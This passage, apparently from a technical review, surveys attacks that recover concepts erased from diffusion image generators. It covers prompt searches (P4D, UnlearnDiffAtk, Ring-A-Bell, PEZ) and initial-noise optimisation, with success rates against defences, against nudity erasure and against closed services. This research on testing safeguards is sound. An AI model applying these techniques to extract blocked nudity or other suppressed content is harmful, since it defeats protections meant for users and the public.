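Averaged over all seven methods, recognition rose from 9.9% to 57.9%. Results for other kinds of concept were similar. Fifty people rated on a five-point scale how well pictures matched an artist's style, and the average rating rose from 1.31 to 3.7. A celebrity detector recognised two film stars in 8% of pictures before the attack and 67% after it. For nudity, the average count of exposed body parts rose from 26 to 171. The unedited model's count was 100, so the learned word did more than undo the erasure and elicited nudity more strongly than the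 benchmark's own prompts did.

Pham and colleagues concluded that their attack could fully circumvent all seven methods, but some of the individual results do not support so strong a claim. Forget-Me-Not's model produced no recognisable churches or English springer spaniels even under attack, and Selective Amnesia had barely erased churches in the first place. The team noted that models that resisted the attack could also produce poor images of other things, which would make their resistance less valuable. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion was the hardest defence to get around, but it could completely change what a picture showed.

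The team tested whether textual inversion could be teaching the model a concept it had never learned. They tried the method on four film characters, two common in the training data and two rare or absent. They also trained small generators on handwritten digits, with and without the zeros. In both cases the method worked much worse for concepts the model had rarely or never seen, though the team judged this by looking at sample pictures. The words learned on edited models also worked in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, which supports the idea that erasure had changed which inputs lead to the concept without removing the concept from the model.

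### Matching the original model

A learned vector is not a prompt. Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, searched for actual text, using the unedited model as a guide. Their method, P4D, first has the original model (weights $\theta_0$) draw a church from an ordinary prompt with embedding $c$. It adds noise to that picture's latent and looks for a prompt, with embedding $c^*$, that makes the edited model (weights $\theta$) predict the same noise:

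$$\min_{c^*}\; \lVert \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,t,c^*)\rVert^2$$

If the two predictions agree at every step, both models follow the same path from noise to image and end at the same church. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) shows that this objective, summed over all steps, minimises the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the two models' paths. P4D samples one step at a time instead of summing over all of them. The method needs white-box access to both models, and the models must be similar enough for their noise predictions to be comparable.

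One version of P4D writes a prompt of fixed length from scratch. Another inserts new tokens between the words of the original prompt. Chin and colleagues kept only test prompts on which the defence had worked, generated three pictures per prompt and counted a success if a detector found the target in any of them. Against ESD, the version that starts from scratch recovered cars for 40% of prompts and French horns for 63%. The version that inserts tokens recovered them for 35% and 30%. At least one version succeeded on 57% of the car prompts and 73% of the French horn prompts, so the two often succeeded on different prompts.

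Their results for Safe Latent Diffusion show that attacking a defence directly can overstate its strength. With the safety guidance running during the search, the version of the attack that starts from scratch succeeded on 26% of nudity prompts against the strongest setting. When the researchers switched the guidance off for the search and back on for the final test, success rose to 41%. The defence had worked more by hiding useful gradients from the search than by removing vulnerabilities. Work on image classifiers had already found the same problem, known as obfuscated gradients.

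### Making a target picture likely

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, dispensed with the second model. Their attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, starts from any picture $x$ of the erased concept and uses the fact that a diffusion model can also serve as a classifier. Let $E(c)$ be the average error of the edited model's noise predictions on $x$ when it receives prompt $c$. If all prompts are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives approximately

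$$p_\theta(c\mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(c)}}{\sum_j e^{-E(c_j)}}$$

The attack looks for the prompt $c'$ with the highest probability. The errors of the competing prompts do not depend on $c'$, so the search only has to minimise

$$E(c') = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c')\rVert^2\,\right]$$

*To Generate or Not?* derives this objective through an inequality, but the simpler argument shows that it is equivalent to the original one. It is also the objective of textual inversion, except that the search is over a few real tokens placed before an ordinary prompt instead of a free vector.

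Zhang and colleagues compared the two prompt attacks on models from which ESD had erased a single target, using 50 prompts per target. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded, as judged by an image classifier.

| Erased target | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 14 | 56 | 60 |
| Parachute | 4 | 48 | 54 |
| Tench (a fish) | 2 | 28 | 36 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 20 | 24 |
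| Van Gogh's style | 2 | 30 | 32 |

For Van Gogh, these figures count only pictures for which the classifier ranked his style first. Counting any picture with his style in the top three raises the rate to 76% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 16% without an attack. The rates include prompts that worked with no attack, so for churches the search itself added 46 percentage points. Forget-Me-Not did worse than ESD, as at least 96% of prompts succeeded for each of the four objects. This is hard to reconcile with textual inversion's complete failure to recover churches from Forget-Me-Not, unless the two teams' erased models differed considerably. Pham and colleagues had to tune Forget-Me-Not themselves because its inventors had published no training details for objects.

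The two attacks are close enough that the choice of objective probably matters less than the details of the search. For objects, UnlearnDiffAtk was faster, taking 31 minutes per prompt on one graphics card compared with P4D's 44. For erased nudity, Chin and colleagues had also tried an objective almost identical to UnlearnDiffAtk's as a baseline, which succeeded on 27% of prompts compared with P4D's 51%. Zhang and colleagues may have closed this gap by keeping the original prompt and adding tokens in front of it, though neither study isolates the effect of doing so.

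A more serious concern is that much of an attack's success may come from repeated tries rather than from optimisation. Against ESD's model with nudity erased, the original prompts succeeded 20% of the time and UnlearnDiffAtk 76%. Adding random tokens, with as many tries as the attack had optimisation steps, succeeded 58% of the time. Repeated random changes therefore account for about two thirds of the attack's gain over the original prompts. In Chin and colleagues' experiments, a single random insertion succeeded only 14% of the time, so the number of tries makes a large difference. These results suggest that ESD's erasure is fragile even against random changes, and that an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without a random baseline given the same number of tries.

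### Moving along a concept direction

Ring-A-Bell, the attack by Hsu and colleagues, needs neither the edited model nor the original. It uses only a text encoder $f$, such as the public CLIP encoder. The researchers write $N$ pairs of sentences that differ in a single concept, for example one about a village with a church and one about the same village without it. Subtracting the embeddings and averaging over the pairs gives a direction for the concept:

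$$\hat c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(P_i^{\text{with}})-f(P_i^{\text{without}})\big]$$

The averaging cancels whatever is peculiar to each village. The attack then adds a multiple $\eta$ of this direction to the embedding of an ordinary prompt $P$ and searches for tokens $\hat P$ whose embedding comes close to the sum:

$$\min_{\hat P}\; \lVert f(\hat P) - (f(P)+\eta\,\hat c)\rVert^2$$

The attacker completes the search before contacting the target, so the attack also works with black-box access. It relies on the target using a similar text encoder and on its safeguards missing indirect ways of expressing the concept.

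A blind attack does worse on some defences. For nudity, it raised the success rate against ESD from 13% to 36%, or to 56% when success under any of three configurations counted. For violence, the rate rose from 42% to 54%, or to 86% with three configurations. Adding an image filter after ESD cut the single-configuration rate to 9% for nudity but only to 49% for violence. Of the four closed services that the team tried in September 2023, three had prompt filters that would have blocked nearly all the nudity prompts unless they were edited further by hand.

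The choice of sentence pairs also affected the score. Against ESD, pairs that were all about blood gave a 66% success rate for violence, while a broader set that included firearms and robbery gave 54%. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the classifier judging the images detects blood especially easily, which would make the higher rate misleading as a measure of the attack's strength.

### From numbers back to tokens

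P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk both search with gradients but must end with real tokens. Optimising free vectors first and then replacing each with the nearest token vector in the vocabulary (projection) works badly. Token vectors are sparse in their 768-dimensional space, so the nearest one may be far away, and replacing several at once can destroy an effect that depended on the exact combination.

P4D takes its solution from Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, whose algorithm, PEZ, projects at every step. It keeps a set of free vectors $P$ as a running record, and repeats two operations:

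$$P' = \mathrm{Proj}(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \gamma\,\nabla_{P'}L(P')$$

The algorithm computes the loss and its gradient for the real tokens $P'$, but applies the change to the free vectors $P$. A single step of size $\gamma$ may be too small to change any token, but the free vectors accumulate the steps, so steps in a consistent direction eventually move one of them close enough to a different token to be projected onto it. An algorithm that keeps only the projected tokens can stay stuck, since each small step is projected back to the same token. Researchers had used the same method to train neural networks whose weights can take only a few values.

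Projection loses precision and readability. Wen and colleagues' prompts mixed informative words with fragments that are not words. Adding a loss term that rewards fluent text can help. In tests on language models, fluent prompts transferred to other models slightly better on average, but the differences were smaller than the uncertainty.

Projection can make an attack more successful, even though it restricts the search to real tokens. Free vectors include every real prompt as a special case, so the best free solution has a loss at least as low as the best projected one. Yet when Chin and colleagues dropped the projection from P4D, success for French horns fell from 63% to 25% in the version that starts from scratch. For cars, it fell from 40% to 34% in that version but rose from 35% to 42% in the version that inserts tokens. Presumably the free vectors often fitted the loss at individual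 denoising steps without producing a good picture, and projection prevented some of this overfitting.

### Searching without gradients

An attacker without access to gradients has to propose prompts, score them and use the scores to propose better ones. The simplest method is token substitution, which changes one word or character and keeps the change if the score improves. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a greedy search of this kind that introduces typing errors. It scores each prompt by how much the set of images it produces differs from the set produced by the original prompt, so the search finds unreliable behaviour in general rather than prompts that produce a chosen target.

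A genetic algorithm keeps a population of prompts. In each round it retains those with the best scores, combines parts of them and changes some tokens at random. Ring-A-Bell uses one, with distance in the text encoder's space as the score. Against ESD with nudity erased, it succeeded on 36% of prompts, compared with 12% for PEZ, which minimised the same distance using gradients, so gradients are not always an advantage when the result must be text. PEZ did better against negative prompts, 57% to 35%. The genetic search scores hundreds of thousands of candidates, which is practical only because scoring a prompt doesn't require generating an image. At three seconds per image, generating that many would take about three weeks.

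Reinforcement learning trains a model to write the prompts. Let $\pi_\phi$ be a model with weights $\phi$ that proposes a prompt $p$, and let $R$ be a reward computed from the picture, such as a classifier's score for "church", minus a penalty if a filter blocks the request. Training maximises the average reward, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\phi}[R(p)] = \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\phi}\big[R(p)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(p)\big]$$

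The right-hand side contains gradients of the prompt-writing model but not of the generator, so the attacker only needs to see the generator's results. However, one number per picture provides much less information than a gradient with thousands of entries.

A general language model can also propose prompts without being trained for the task, if it is given its earlier attempts with either their scores or a description of what each picture showed. The objective is the same, but the proposals are ordinary sentences, so the search doesn't have to project embeddings back onto tokens. The search covers only wording that a language model would generate, which excludes the strange token combinations that gradient methods find.

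With black-box access, the surrogate score usually comes from the finished picture. *DSS* (2026) uses such a score to test its own defence. The attack searches for a prompt that maximises a concept detector's score on the protected generator's output, with every part of the defence running. This avoids assuming that matching noise predictions will produce the right picture, but the search can find prompts whose pictures the detector wrongly scores highly.

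### Later use of the attacks

P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell are now standard tests for new erasure methods. *FlowErase-OPD* applies all three to flow-matching models, and *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* still used existing attack protocols to test its method in October 2026. Erasure has become harder to reverse in some cases. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 76% of the time against ESD with nudity erased and 65% against a version trained on adversarial prompts. When the researchers also changed the target that erasure steers the model towards, success fell to 6%.

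Methods that need less compute have made less progress. *TEA* (2026) describes training-free erasure, which includes closed-form edits, as still vulnerable to adversarial prompts. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), the closed-form method RECE resisted Ring-A-Bell slightly better than the paper's own method but did more damage to unrelated concepts.

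### What text search can control

Searching the text works best for making an object or a style appear. UnlearnDiffAtk reached the same 60% success rate whether its target pictures of churches came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 2.1, although the pictures were different. Its objective averages over many draws of noise, so it favours prompts that fit the target's general content, and the exact arrangement matters little.

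Composition is much harder to control. Gal and colleagues found that their learned words captured the essence of an object better than its precise shape. The model could combine two learned concepts in one picture but failed to place them side by side. They attributed this failure to training on pictures that each showed a single concept. Such relations are also hard to produce with ordinary prompts.

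A text prompt found by attacking one model can be entered into any other, though its effect may change. A learned vector can be entered only into models whose token vectors have the same length. In Chin and colleagues' tests, 95% of the prompts that P4D found against ESD also worked against the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which is built on the same version of Stable Diffusion. Only 18% of the prompts found against Safe Latent Diffusion worked against ESD, so a shared text encoder does not guarantee that prompts will transfer. Prompts that UnlearnDiffAtk found against ESD's version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded 82% of the time against Forget-Me-Not on version 1.4, but 39% on version 2.0 and 49% on version 2.1. The newer versions have a different text encoder and were trained on filtered data, and the experiment does not show how much each change contributed to the drop.

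In March 2024, Chin and colleagues also tested prompts that had worked against all four of their open test models on closed services. The prompts worked 31% of the time on Midjourney and 9% of the time on DALL·E 3. Both services have changed since, but the results show that prompts found on other models can be much less effective against a service with several safeguards of its own.

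## Searching the initial noise

The text searches described so far mostly do not choose the initial noise. They average over many draws or accept whichever one the generator makes. Even with the same prompt, a different draw can bring back a concept that a developer has erased, and someone who can set the noise directly can search for such a draw.

### Trying the same prompt again

Tests of concept erasure often generate one picture per prompt from a fixed seed, which makes them easy to repeat. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) checked how far such tests can be trusted. They gave 200 nudity prompts from a benchmark to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and to versions of it from which various methods had erased nudity. Each model made one picture per prompt from the benchmark's fixed seed and 20 more from other seeds, and a detector counted the pictures containing nudity.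 For prompts with no detected nudity on the fixed seed, the team then measured how often it appeared in the other pictures.

The table gives results for seven erasure methods. EAP, RECELER, ACE and SalUn are newer methods that, like ESD, fine-tune the model. The last column shows the return rate after the team applied its own remedy.

| Erasure method | Failures, fixed seed (of 200) | Failures, 20 seeds (of 4,000) | Return rate after a pass | With the remedy |
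|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 169 | 3,408 | 70% | |
| Forget-Me-Not | 152 | 3,245 | 55% | |
| UCE | 71 | 1,339 | 25% | |
| EAP | 65 | 1,142 | 25% | 10% |
| RECELER | 39 | 693 | 12% | 6% |
| ESD | 28 | 510 | 7% | 2% |
| ACE | 28 | 491 | 4% | 0.5% |
| SalUn | 4 | 88 | 1% | |

For six of the seven methods in the table, the concept returned in 1% to 25% of pictures. The maximum of 55%, which Komaei Koma and colleagues highlight, comes from Forget-Me-Not, which had hardly erased anything to begin with. SalUn had the 1% rate, but its pictures matched their prompts less well and looked less realistic than those of any other method tested.

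The quick test with a fixed seed estimated ESD's average failure rate quite well. ESD failed on 14% of prompts with that seed and in 12.75% of pictures over 20 seeds. But the test cannot show that any particular prompt is safe, and small counts can mislead when two methods are close. In a later experiment on a one-step model, *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) compared EAP with a version trained against optimised noise. The new version had slightly more failures on the fixed seed (14 instead of 12) but far fewer over 20 seeds (168 instead of 297).

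Erasure misses some of the initial noise that produces a concept, which *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* attributes to how fine-tuning methods choose their training examples. Each update risks damaging unrelated content, so a method can make only a limited number of them. It uses those updates on random draws of noise, many of which no longer produce the concept and so add little to the training.

The remedy concentrates the updates on draws that still fail. At each step, the model generates pictures from $N = 20$ noises, and a classifier gives picture $i$ a score $a_i$ between 0 and 1 for the concept. The training loss for that picture receives the weight

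$$w_i = \frac{a_i}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} a_j + \gamma}$$

where the small constant $\gamma$ prevents division by zero once the concept has nearly gone. Only the four highest-weighted pictures contribute to the update. The loss itself stays the same, so the remedy works with any method that trains in steps, but not with closed-form edits such as UCE.

The remedy cut the return rate by an average of 67% across the four methods it was applied to. The researchers used one detector for training and another for the final count, and people who looked at 2,000 pictures per method broadly agreed with the count. The model is therefore unlikely to have merely learned to evade the detector it was trained with. The remedy also lowered the success rates of Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk, neither of which searches the noise.

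The benefits were less clear for other concepts. With objects, recognition of the erased class rose slightly for three of the four methods, for example from 0.0% to 1.1% for EAP. The remedy mainly helped preserve the other objects, whose recognition rate under RECELER rose from 72.5% to 79.9%. In the nudity experiment, image realism improved for two methods and worsened for two. Training and testing both sample a finite number of noises, so both could miss those that very rarely trigger the concept.

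### The arithmetic of repeated sampling

A low failure rate per picture can still mean a high chance of failure for a persistent user. If each picture has an independent chance $q$ of showing the erased concept, the chance of at least one such picture among $n$ is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 5\%$ and $n = 20$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. At three seconds per picture, the 20 attempts take one minute. Even at the 0.5% that ACE reached with the remedy, 100 attempts would give a 39% chance.

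These figures assume that every prompt carries the same risk. If instead one prompt in 20 always failed and the rest never did, the average failure rate would still be 5%, but repeating a randomly chosen prompt 20 times would give only a 5% chance of a failure. Real prompts presumably fall between these extremes, so the formula gives an upper limit when $q$ is an average over different prompts. To find out what a user could get by retrying, a tester needs to try many prompts with several seeds each.

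Random sampling is impractical when the right noise is rare. If one draw in a million produces the target, a user needs about 693,000 pictures for an even chance of seeing it, which takes 24 days at three seconds per picture. For targets like that, it makes sense to use each picture to help choose the next noise.

### Following a score back to the noise

Gradient ascent keeps the prompt $p$ fixed and repeatedly changes the noise $z$ a little, in the direction that raises the surrogate score $s$ of the generated picture $G(p,z)$:

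$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z\, s\big(G(p,z)\big)$$

The step size is $\eta$. The difficulty lies in computing the gradient. A text embedding enters the denoiser at every step, so a searcher can get useful information from a single step. The initial noise enters only at the beginning, and its effect on the finished latent $z_0$ passes through every later latent:

$$\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_T} = \frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_1}\,\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial z_2}\cdots\frac{\partial z_{T-1}}{\partial z_T}$$

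If each of 50 factors shrank the signal by 10%, 0.5% of it would be left, while 50 factors that each enlarged it by 10% would multiply it by 117. Real steps are less uniform, but the product can easily become too small or too erratic to guide a search. The computer also has to store or recompute the intermediate results of all the steps, which takes a lot of memory or time.

One-step generators, such as SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX-schnell, avoid most of this problem. Developers make them by distillation, training a new model to produce in one pass what the original produces in many. Because there is no long chain of factors, gradients from the score reach the noise "cleanly and without degradation", according to *CARINOX* (2025).

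*ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) optimises the initial noise to improve ordinary pictures. It takes 20 to 50 seconds per picture, while earlier methods took 10 to 40 minutes. The researchers also compared it with an older search through a 50-step model, using the same score for how well a picture matches its prompt. The older search raised the score by 0.03 in 20 minutes, while ReNO raised it by 0.12 in 10 seconds, although on a different generator.

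ReNO's full objective adds up several reward models $R_i$, which are networks that predict how much people will like a picture or how well it fits the prompt, each with a weight $\lambda_i$:

$$\max_z\;\sum_i \lambda_i R_i\big(G(p,z),p\big) + K(z)$$

The last term is a regulariser, which keeps the noise similar to a random draw:

$$K(z) = (d-1)\log\lVert z\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the noise and $\lVert z\rVert$ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared values. Up to a constant, $K$ is the log-probability that random noise has this length. The derivative of $K$ with respect to the length is $(d-1)/\lVert z\rVert - \lVert z\rVert$, which is zero when $\lVert z\rVert = \sqrt{d-1}$. For noise of 16,384 values, the regulariser therefore favours a length of almost 128.

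On SD-Turbo, ReNO raised the average score on GenEval, a benchmark that checks pictures with an object detector, from 0.49 to 0.62. In a user study, people preferred its pictures to plain SD-Turbo's 77% of the time. The method does not require a harmless goal. In *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, Komaei Koma and colleagues ran the same search on models with erased concepts, using a prompt that named the erased concept, to find noises that brought it back.

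A searcher can also do without gradients. One option is to add small random changes $\xi_i$ to the current noise, score the $n$ resulting pictures, and combine the changes according to how well they did:

$$g = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)\,\xi_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the changes, $r_i$ is the score of picture $i$, and $\bar r$ is the average score. Each update moves the noise towards changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes a family of methods built on this estimate. These methods need only the scores, but the searcher must be able to supply the exact noise, and each update requires many pictures.

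In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that samplers that add fresh noise at every step are easier to search than deterministic ones if the searcher controls all the noise. They optimised the noise added at later steps together with the initial noise. Over 50 steps, this gave the search roughly 50 times as many numbers to adjust, and the score rose faster.

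### High scores without the target

A search finds whatever raises the score, which may not be what the searcher wanted. Tang and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a black duck and optimised the noise for brightness, measured as the average pixel value. After 50 steps the duck was white. In *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a similar search for darkness produced an almost completely black picture without the white cat the prompt asked for. When the search optimised a beauty score, a prompt for a fly produced an attractive picture with no fly.

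Tang and colleagues trace many of these failures to the noise. The search can move it into regions that random sampling almost never reaches, where the denoiser was not trained and makes large errors. When they added a penalty for implausible noise, the pictures stayed closer to their prompts at the same level of brightness or darkness.

Zhai and colleagues argue that no limit on the noise can be enough, because tiny changes to it sometimes produce a very different picture. Their method, MIRA, instead penalises an estimate of how far the distribution of pictures has moved from the one the original noise would give. In a study, 100 participants preferred its pictures to those from Tang and colleagues' search 80% of the time. With the larger model SDXL, the figure was only 56%, so the problem may be less serious with better generators or better scores.

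The same experiments suggest that a guided search helps most when random draws rarely produce the desired result. When both methods had equal computing time, a language model judge preferred MIRA's picture to the best of 50 random draws 53% of the time when the goal was beauty and 80% of the time when it was darkness. Random draws often include a fairly attractive picture but hardly ever a very dark one. An attacker who faces a weak erasure may therefore do about as well with more random draws as with a guided search.

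A second score that the search does not optimise is a useful check. Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, raised a beauty score on FLUX from 6.0 to 8.9 in under four minutes, while ReNO reached 7.1 in the same time. PickScore, a separate predictor of human preference, stayed at about 0.22 throughout, so the search evidently did not ruin the images. But if the images had improved as much as the beauty score did, PickScore should have risen too, so much of the gain was probably specific to the beauty score.

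### SAGE: one method for noise, embeddings and words

Liu and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to separate a generator's failures from a classifier's, using a search method called SAGE. Every prompt asks for a photo of a common object, such as a cat, and SAGE usually looks for inputs that make the generator leave the object out, which is the reverse of an attack on erasure. It can search the initial noise, a free token vector, or ordinary English.

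SAGE starts from randomly drawn noise and searches for a change of at most 1 to each number in it. To get a usable gradient through many denoising steps, it temporarily mixes a little of the change into a partly denoised latent, which lets the gradient skip the earlier steps. SAGE removes this shortcut before generating the final image. The researchers found that a classifier's top prediction differed between images made with and without the shortcut in only 0.02% of cases.

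Searching embeddings is simpler than searching English prompts. SAGE adds one free token vector to the end of the prompt and uses gradients to optimise it, much as textual inversion does. For English prompts, a language model proposes at least 100 possible next words. SAGE optimises free vectors for the next two positions while pulling the first towards the nearest proposed word, then adds the closest word to the prompt and repeats. Looking two positions ahead helps because a word that is harmless by itself may make the next one more effective.

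All of these searches need a score for whether the object is present. Liu and colleagues added the outputs of several image classifiers and an object detector, but people could still plainly see the object in many of the supposed failures. The classifiers relied too heavily on texture and made mistakes on images in unusual styles. The researchers therefore trained another classifier on outlines alone to make it use shape. In a test of 40 searches, adding this classifier raised the share of genuine failures from 32.5% to 77.5%.

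Three people rated each picture on a five-point scale. The table compares their ratings with the classifiers' results on Stable Diffusion 2.1. It covers SAGE and three simpler baselines: projected gradient descent for the noise, random vectors for the embedding, and a greedy word-by-word search for the prompt.

| What the search changes | Baseline, by classifier | Baseline, by people | SAGE, by classifier | SAGE, by people |
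|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial noise | 64.3% | 12.5% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Token vector | 0% | 0% | 100% | 87.5% |
| English prompt | 9.6% | 6.4% | 55.3% | 59.8% |

Plain gradient descent on the noise had a fairly high success rate until people checked the pictures and rejected four fifths of its apparent successes. The table's rows are not directly comparable because the threshold for success differed. A token vector counted as a success only if more than 80% of the pictures generated from 100 random noises were failures, whereas an English prompt needed only 10%. The successful English prompts produced failures 67.5% of the time on average.

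SAGE revealed four kinds of failure:

- Some ordinary prompts confuse the model. When asked for a cat fighting a fish, Stable Diffusion 2.1 left out the cat in 97% of pictures, apparently because a "fighting fish" is a kind of fish. Numbers, unusual viewpoints and parts of objects also caused trouble.
- Some noises that look like normal random draws produce distorted pictures, whatever the prompt.
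- Other such noises produce a natural-looking background without the object.
- Some token vectors override the rest of the prompt, so that a request for a cat always gives a car. A few worked with many different prompts, and the researchers also found vectors that elicited unsafe content.

A better text encoder helps with some of these failures. DeepFloyd, a generator that uses a large language model to encode prompts, failed on 26.5% of pictures in which one thing acts on another, compared with 90.4% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Yet searches of its initial noise succeeded 74.6% of the time by human judgement, so a better encoder evidently does not protect a model from bad starting noise.

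The models also left out requested objects without any search. For five objects that SAGE had identified as fragile, including umbrellas and basketballs, random noise produced unrelated pictures 2.7% of the time with Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% with version 1.5 and 50.5% with GLIDE, an older model. The search had therefore shown where ordinary failures were common, which is probably more useful to a developer than any single noise it found.

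### What counts as plausible noise

Researchers want the noise they find to look like a random draw, because a picture made from very unusual noise reveals little about what users will see. The simplest test is the noise's length. Each of its 16,384 numbers has an average square of 1, so the squares add up to about 16,384, and the length, which is the square root of that sum, is about 128. The standard deviation of the length is only 0.7, so nearly all random draws have almost the same length.

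The all-zero noise has the highest probability density of any point, because each number is most likely to be near zero. But 16,384 independent numbers are almost never all near zero at once. A length of 0 is about 180 standard deviations below the typical length.

Now suppose that a search changes the numbers by $a$ on average (more exactly, by a root mean square of $a$), in a direction unrelated to the original noise. The change has a length of $128a$ and lies almost at right angles to the noise, so by Pythagoras the new length is

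$$\sqrt{128^2+(128a)^2} = 128\sqrt{1+a^2}$$

For $a = 0.1$, the length grows by about 0.6, which is within the normal variation. For $a = 1$, it grows by about 53, to 181, and random sampling would never produce noise that long. If the change instead points in the same direction as the noise, so that every number grows in proportion, even $a = 0.1$ adds 12.8 to the length.

SAGE's limit of 1 per number is therefore far too loose to guarantee plausible noise, so Liu and colleagues tested each result afterwards. They flagged a noise if its mean or variance was too far from the expected value, or if the Shapiro–Wilk test rejected the hypothesis that its numbers came from a bell curve. This flagged 12.7% of SAGE's successful noises and 75% of the baseline's. The 12.7% is a good result, since the Shapiro–Wilk test should reject about 5% of genuine random draws.

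The variance limit of 1.05 was looser than it looks, because it allowed a length of up to 131, more than four standard deviations above normal. A change uncorrelated with the original noise could average about 0.22 per number and still pass. Most of SAGE's noises must therefore have changed by much less than the permitted 1, or in directions that partly cancelled the original numbers.

Length is also easy to fake, because a searcher can rescale the finished noise to a length of 128. Length, mean, variance and Shapiro–Wilk also do not depend on the order of the numbers. Sorting a genuine random draw from smallest to largest leaves all four results unchanged, but it turns the noise into a smooth ramp that chance would almost never produce. Hwang and Sung give the example of noise that contains the shape of the letter A, which a penalty on length alone does not remove.

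Their stricter test breaks the noise down into waves of different frequencies. No frequency dominates in random noise, so they divide the frequencies into small blocks and require each block to have the strength that chance would give it. A letter or a ramp fails because most of its strength is in a few low-frequency waves. Random noise comes very close to passing. Among a million random draws, the cosine similarity between a draw and the nearest noise that met the requirements exactly was never below 0.988, where 1 means the same direction.

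Even a noise that passes every test may belong to a group that users will never meet. Liu and colleagues found whole connected regions of noise that gave distorted pictures, and concluded that random sampling can reach them with non-zero probability. That is true but says little in so many dimensions. Consider all the noises in which every number lies within 0.1 of some chosen value. The chance that one random number falls in such a range is at most 8%, so for all 16,384 the chance is at most

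$$0.08^{16{,}384} \approx 10^{-18{,}000}$$

The failing regions may be far larger than that. But only random sampling can show how common a failure is, so a developer can learn more about everyday risk from the counts over 20 seeds than from the most refined search.

### What the noise controls and who can set it

The noise strongly influences whether a requested object appears. On GenEval, ReNO raised SD-Turbo's success rate from 51% to 82% for drawing two requested objects together and from 38% to 60% for drawing the right number of objects. The noise also affects colour and brightness, sometimes in ways that a prompt can't. Tang and colleagues obtained completely dark or bright backgrounds from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people had previously achieved only by fine-tuning the model.

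Layout also seems to depend on the initial noise, since it forms early in denoising. When Liu and colleagues took gradients from only the last few denoising steps, the search tended to change a picture's style but not the outline of the object.

Relations between objects are much harder to control. ReNO raised SD-Turbo's success rate at placing one object correctly relative to another from 7% to only 12%. The cause may be the reward models rather than the noise. Eyring and colleagues suspect that these models capture such relations poorly, which would have given the search little guidance.

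In most of these experiments, the prompt specified the subject, and the noise determined whether and how it appeared. Inversion, which computes a noise from an existing picture, gives much finer control. An optimised noise is harder to reuse across models than a prompt. SDXL-Turbo's noise consists of 16,384 numbers and FLUX's of 65,536, so a noise found for one is the wrong size for the other.

In *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, Komaei Koma and colleagues acknowledge that their search is generally unavailable on services that accept only prompts, since it has to set every number in the noise. Choosing a seed, where a service allows it, gives much less control. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated noise, so customers have no gradient to follow and can only try one seed after another. Without a seed setting, they can usually still get new noise by resubmitting the same prompt.

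## Does recovering an erased concept show that the model still holds it?

Researchers who recover an erased concept often conclude that the erasure hid the concept without removing it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, wrote that the success of their attack "proves that current methods merely obscure concepts". The argument behind such claims runs roughly as follows:

1. A model that does not hold a concept cannot produce it from any plausible input.
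2. A search found an input from which the erased model produces the concept.
3. That input is plausible and does not itself carry the picture.
4. So the model still holds the concept.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. Whether they are true depends a great deal on which input the search changed.

### Drawing something the model never learned

Textual inversion gives reason to doubt that a model can produce only what it already holds. Gal and colleagues used it to make a model draw a particular teapot that was presumably absent from its training images. Those images included many other teapots, and the learned word specified a suitable mixture of their features. A model trained on no images of churches could likewise have learned stone walls, pointed towers and stained glass, and the right input might make it combine them into something most people would call a church.

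The premise is easier to defend as a claim about degree, since a model that has learned a concept should need much less help to produce it. Pham and colleagues found some support for this in their small digit generators, where textual inversion worked much worse for a digit missing from the training data. Their experiment has the right kind of control, a model that never had the concept. For photographs, that control would be a second full-size generator trained on everything except churches. Training it would probably take a lot of compute, since Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours.

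It is usually easier to show that the search found the concept than that the model still holds it, because people can look at the picture. Recovery is doubtful when only a classifier has checked the picture.

### How much of the picture the input carries

A program that returns whatever picture it receives will produce a picture of a church when given one, but nobody would say that it holds the concept of a church. The less information an input carries, the more of the resulting picture must come from the model.

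Five tokens from Stable Diffusion's vocabulary of 49,408 carry at most

$$5\times\log_2 49{,}408 \approx 78 \text{ bits}$$

or about ten bytes. No recognisable picture fits into ten bytes. If five added tokens bring back a church, its walls and windows must come from the weights.

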